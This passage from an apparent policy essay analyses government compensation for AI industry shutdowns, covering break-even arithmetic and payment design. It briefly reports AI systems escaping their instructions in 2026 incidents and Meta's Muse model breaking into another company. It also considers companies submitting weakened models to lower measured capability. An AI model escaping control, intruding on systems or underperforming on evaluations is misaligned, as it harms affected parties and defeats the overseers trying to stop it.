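Money may also fail to persuade executives who think stopping is wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An executive with these views needs evidence of danger, or assurance that foreign rivals will stop too, more than he needs compensation. Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block training and releases when the risks are unacceptable, so he accepts some compulsory limits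 in principle.

### Putting AI into the break-even condition

A promise of compensation can make a shutdown easier, but it may also create extra danger. Under the earlier break-even condition, the promise helps if, on balance, it reduces expected harm by more than the cost to society of funding the payment.

Nobody knows *π*₀, the chance of danger without a promise. No government has had to shut down the AI industry, and although the incidents of 2026 show that AI systems can escape their instructions, we can't estimate from them how often this will become an emergency.

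The increase from *π*₀ to *π*₁, the chance of danger with a promise, is also a guess. The estimate from German banks implied that a large rise in the expected chance of rescue made distress about 42 percent more likely. The effect may be smaller for AI companies because they are short of chips, or larger because bigger models are more dangerous. It would help to know how companies' borrowing costs change when a shutdown becomes more likely, since a promise would work partly through those costs.

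The chance *q*₀ that the government can carry out a necessary shutdown without a promise depends on the kind of order. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours without any promise of payment, so the government may already have a good chance of stopping one company for a few weeks. It has no comparable experience with ordering every company to stop for a year.

A promise can be worthwhile even if *q*₀ is already high, because the harm comes from the shutdowns that fail. Raising *q* from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the number of failures. If funding the payment cost nothing, the promise would help as long as it less than doubled the chance of danger. But the government would also be paying for many shutdowns that would have happened without payment. If *π* rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and *λ*, the cost to society of raising each dollar of public money, is 0.3, the harm has to be more than about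 8.6 times the payment for the promise to be worthwhile. When the promise raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.7, the harm had to be only 1.8 times the payment.

Estimates of *H*, the harm from a danger that nobody stops, vary too widely for a single figure. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would allow an emergency order after unintended behaviour that caused $100 million of damage, but past damage isn't a measure of how much more would follow if the system kept running. If the possible harm is an enormous catastrophe, the funding cost is negligible by comparison. The question is then whether the promise reduces the chance of a failed shutdown enough to outweigh the greater chance of danger.

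The payment *C* is the term that lawmakers can control. Scripps News put Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion in late November. If a shutdown destroyed the whole company and the government paid its full value, raising the money would cost society about $390 billion at a *λ* of 0.3. With the more favourable assumptions about *π* and *q*, the harm would then have to exceed about $2.3 trillion. A payment of $50 billion would lower that threshold to about $90 billion, but only if it eased a shutdown as much as the larger sum would, which it probably would not.

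The value of 0.3 for *λ* is also an assumption, but economists can estimate *λ* from ordinary taxes. Better evidence on *π* and *q* would improve the calculation more than better estimates of *λ*.

### Choosing what to pay for

The two invented companies would receive very different amounts under different terms. Suppose each spent $40 billion of its $60 billion before a cut-off date, and all of its equipment is two years old. Amounts in the table are again in billions of dollars.

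| What the government refunds | Successful company, worth 150 | Failing company, worth 30 | Failing company's owners after debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past costs | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Costs before the cut-off date | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Costs, less a fifth for each year of age | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Costs or current value, whichever is lower | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Three of the four rules stop the failing company's owners from profiting. Only the last also stops its lenders from profiting, because under the second and third they would still receive more than the $30 billion the company is worth. None of the rules comes close to covering the successful company's loss, so its shareholders would probably still oppose a shutdown. Its lenders and suppliers might accept a shutdown for less, because they need only what the company owes them.

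#### A cut-off date

For AI companies, a cut-off date would need to apply to money spent or equipment delivered. If the promise covered every contract signed by that date, a company could commit to twenty years of purchases the day before.

AI equipment ages quickly, so a promise that covered only chips installed before 2027 might be worth very little by 2031, when the companies could be running new and more dangerous systems on new chips. They would then have as much reason to resist a shutdown as if no promise had been made. Moving the cutoff to a later date every few years would restore their cooperation, but companies would learn to build in expectation of the next extension.

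#### A cap at past cost

If compensation covered only what a company had already spent, taxpayers would not have to pay for the profits it hoped to make from a dangerous model. The payment would still reward extra spending, as the full refund does in the worked example, unless lawmakers fixed the limit in advance.

AI companies' close ties with their suppliers would make past costs easy to inflate. The confidential prospectus described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors. Such a supplier could raise a bill by $1 billion and return the money by overpaying for the company's shares by the same amount. Neither company would be poorer, but the possible compensation would rise by $1 billion. An auditor should therefore compare each bill with the market price of similar computing power and refund the lower amount.

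#### A declining schedule

If compensation falls as equipment ages, taxpayers don't reimburse companies for chips that have already earned back their cost. But a company could replace its chips early to qualify for the higher rate again. Setting the rate by calendar year, not equipment age, would prevent that, because a chip bought in the third year would qualify for only the third year's rate.

The compensation owed should fall gradually. If a $50 billion liability dropped by $10 billion every January, a government that discovered a danger in December could save $10 billion by waiting a few weeks to order a shutdown. If the liability fell daily at the same annual rate, the government would save only about $27 million for each day it waited.

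#### Safety conditions

The government could compensate only companies that had passed an independent safety inspection. Amodei has proposed mandatory testing and outside evaluators with employee-level access, which could provide the evidence. A company would then have a financial reason to accept the evaluators before an emergency.

An easy inspection would achieve as little as the poultry audits that every farm passed. The commentator TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can write risk-report requirements that a determined company could not game. He also thinks the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Companies may also decide for themselves what a safety rule covers. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to improve later models' capabilities.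 It exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which research counts as safety.

Inspectors would need to test systems without warning, and they would need protection from being fired for reporting bad news. The government would also have to give a company that had failed an inspection a reason to report incidents, such as a lower penalty for prompt disclosure.

#### Excluding shutdowns that the company caused

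A company should not be able to neglect its safeguards and then collect money for the resulting shutdown. But if the promise excluded every shutdown that a company caused, it would cover very few. Under H.R. 9917, all four kinds of incident involve what an AI system did or what someone did to its shutdown controls, and a developer's choices influence almost everything its system does.

Fault would be a better test. TheZvi quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". Under the same standard, a careful company could receive compensation even if its model behaved dangerously, but a careless one could not. Like the negligence exclusion at Hinkley Point C, the rule would also protect a blameless company if a competitor's accident led the government to close the whole industry.

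Several companies may share the blame for an incident. When Meta's Muse model broke into another company in August, Meta said a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, a security start-up, had given the model access to the internet. A court would have to decide whether Meta should have checked the settings. If the exclusion covered only a developer's own mistakes, developers might hand their riskiest tests to contractors.

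#### An industry levy

A levy could make AI companies pay for their own insurance. If a company would receive $50 billion in a shutdown and the chance of one was 2 percent a year, a fair levy would be $1 billion a year. As in the earlier example, the levy would have to rise with both the size and the danger of what the company built.

The fund would run short if a shutdown came early. After five years it would hold $5 billion from this company, against a liability of $50 billion, and an industry-wide order would leave no working companies to make up the difference. Taxpayers would have to lend or give the rest. The levy could still discourage overbuilding in the years before the order.

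Companies could reduce their levy by moving computers abroad or understating what their models can do. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of a shared standard for comparing models' capabilities. If the levy depended on such a score, a company could submit a weaker version of its model for measurement. A levy on chips would be easier to check but would charge the same for a dangerous system as for a harmless one on the same hardware.

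#### Paying workers and customers

The government could instead help the people who depend on an AI company and let its shareholders bear their losses. Voters would probably prefer this, since Americans in the buyout survey were more willing to compensate workers than companies. Shareholders would still have a financial reason to avoid building something the government might have to stop.

They would also have as much reason as before to challenge the order. Payments to workers could reduce opposition from staff, but employees who own shares might still lose more than a year's salary. If the government paid in proportion to salary, a company expecting an order could raise wages or hire more people to increase the payments. A fixed weekly payment, limited to people hired before a certain date, would be harder to exploit.

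Customers may be a more important source of resistance. If a hospital runs its appointments through a single model, officials will hesitate to turn that model off. Compensating the hospital for all its losses would make this worse by giving it less reason to keep a backup. The government could instead pay part of the cost of installing and testing a backup before any emergency, and pay only the cost of switching to it after a shutdown. A hospital that could switch systems in an hour would have much less reason to oppose a shutdown order.
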